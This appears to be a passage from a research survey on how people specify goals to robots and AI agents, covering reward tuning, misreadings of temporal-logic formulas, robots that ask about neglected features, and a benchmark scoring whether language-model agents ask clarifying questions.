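Of the 22 experts in the study who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards, the rankings under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. A comparison of two preference-learning methods under one hand-tuned reward may therefore favour whichever method the engineer used while tuning it.

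### Misreadings of temporal logic

Formulas avoid the trouble with sums, but people misread them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a speaker at a robotics talk made a mistake explaining LTL and nobody in the audience noticed. Over two years, they questioned 158 students of a logic course, in three groups, and 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula.

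The students made errors in all three directions, most often when turning English into a formula. Those errors matter most for a user, because the agent will carry out whatever the formula requires. The researchers made similar errors. Eleven students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped to separate misconceptions from slips.

This can easily happen with one of the practice sentences, "If x1 is ever true at some point, x2 must always be true." The formula $\mathsf{F}\,x_1 \to \mathsf{G}\,x_2$ requires $x_2$ from the first step, even if $x_1$ becomes true later. Someone who means "from then on" needs $\mathsf{G}(x_1 \to \mathsf{G}\,x_2)$. A run in which both become true at the third step and stay true satisfies the second formula but violates the first.

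Checking a finished specification is no easier. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people sets of constraints in signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL but handles measured quantities and time limits. Participants had to decide whether the constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a grid version of capture the flag. Their average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Familiarity with formal methods and level of education both affected accuracy. Siu and colleagues conclude that their data don't support the common belief that formal specifications are inherently readable.

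The success rates of formula-following agents don't account for mistakes users make when writing the formula. If a user writes the intended formula 60% of the time and the policy satisfies 95% of formulas, the user can count on the intended behaviour in only 57% of cases.

### Robots that ask about neglected objectives

A robot can compensate for some human errors by asking about what the user left out. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who guides a robot arm to show it how to carry coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves the arm past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just had too much to attend to.

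Their method looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations, since people tend to hold steady what they are attending to. Let $U$ be a possible set of neglected features and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of feature $i$. The robot finds the set with the highest probability

$$P(U \mid \sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_k^2) \propto P(U) \prod_i P(\sigma_i^2 \mid o_i)$$

where $o_i$ is 0 if feature $i$ belongs to $U$ and 1 otherwise. Simulated demonstrations supply the expected variances for both cases. Suppose the spread in laptop distance is eight times as likely under neglect as under attention, and the spread in the cup's tilt is five times as likely under attention. If all four possible sets were equally likely beforehand, "only the laptop" now has a probability of 40/54, or 74%. The robot tells the user that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations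 with that in mind. When it learns the reward, it relies on the new demonstrations for the laptop and on the old ones for everything else.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. On a scale where 1 spans the whole range of rewards in the test set, the learned reward improved by 0.021 after the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot only showed what it had learned so far. The effect is reliable but small, and much of it comes from how the system weights the demonstrations. Without that weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. Explanations did not reduce the workload participants reported, and only five of the twelve liked them best.

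In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks for comparisons instead of further demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards its beliefs about the others, and selects pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, the selected movements scored an average of 13.0% higher after five questions than with standard comparison learning, and 11.3% higher after ten. These counts exclude the ten earlier demonstrations.

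A study with another twelve people found that the corrected beliefs and the spoken explanations each improved the learned reward, and that using both improved it more than expected from their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the workload. But when a simulated user attended only to a single neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained nothing about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

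In both studies with people, the robot always named the right feature because the researchers had told it which one was missing. They had also told the participants what to care about, so the tests measured how well people convey an assigned preference rather than their own. Both methods depend on a fixed list of features, and a language model removes the ones that a typical person would consider irrelevant. A user with an unusual wish, such as keeping a robot out of a safe storage area, might never be asked about it.

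### A benchmark for language-model agents

Language-model agents face the same choice between assuming and asking. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The phone belongs to an invented person with 3,051 recorded past activities. Each of the 130 requests leaves something out. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can infer the restaurant from past bookings, but it has to ask for the time and the number of guests. A language model plays the user and answers only what the agent asks.

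The scores depend on two kinds of criteria, which a language model judges. Action criteria cover whether the agent carried out the operation, such as making a booking. Personalisation criteria cover each choice that depends on the user. A request has on average about two action criteria and three personalisation criteria, and it counts as a success only if the agent meets them all.

The benchmark also scores the agent's questions. Recall is the share of the details the agent needed to ask for that it actually asked for, and precision is the share of its questions that asked for one of these details for the first time. An agent that asks for the restaurant and the time, but not the number of guests, has a recall and precision of one half if it needed to ask for the number of guests and only one of the other two.

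| Agent | Action | Personalisation | All criteria met | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 64.8% | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 60.9% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 63.9% | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 58.6% | 31.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 55.1% | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
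| Qwen 3.8-27B | 77.5% | 54.4% | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

The best agent met over 90% of the action criteria but fully satisfied fewer than half of the requests. All seven agents asked for too little information. Kimi K3 met 39.3% of the criteria that depended on asking but requested only 15.9% of the details, so it probably guessed a fair number correctly. Ning and colleagues found that adding a clarification phase raised recall and success but lowered precision, as the agents asked more unnecessary questions.

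The personalisation score covers both preferences, such as a favourite restaurant, and missing parts of the task, such as the number of guests. This literature often treats the two separately. The benchmark sorts details by where the agent can find them, which is useful for deciding when to ask, but a low score doesn't show whether an agent is bad at respecting preferences or at noticing incomplete instructions. All 130 requests also come from the same invented person, so the results may differ for users with less regular habits.
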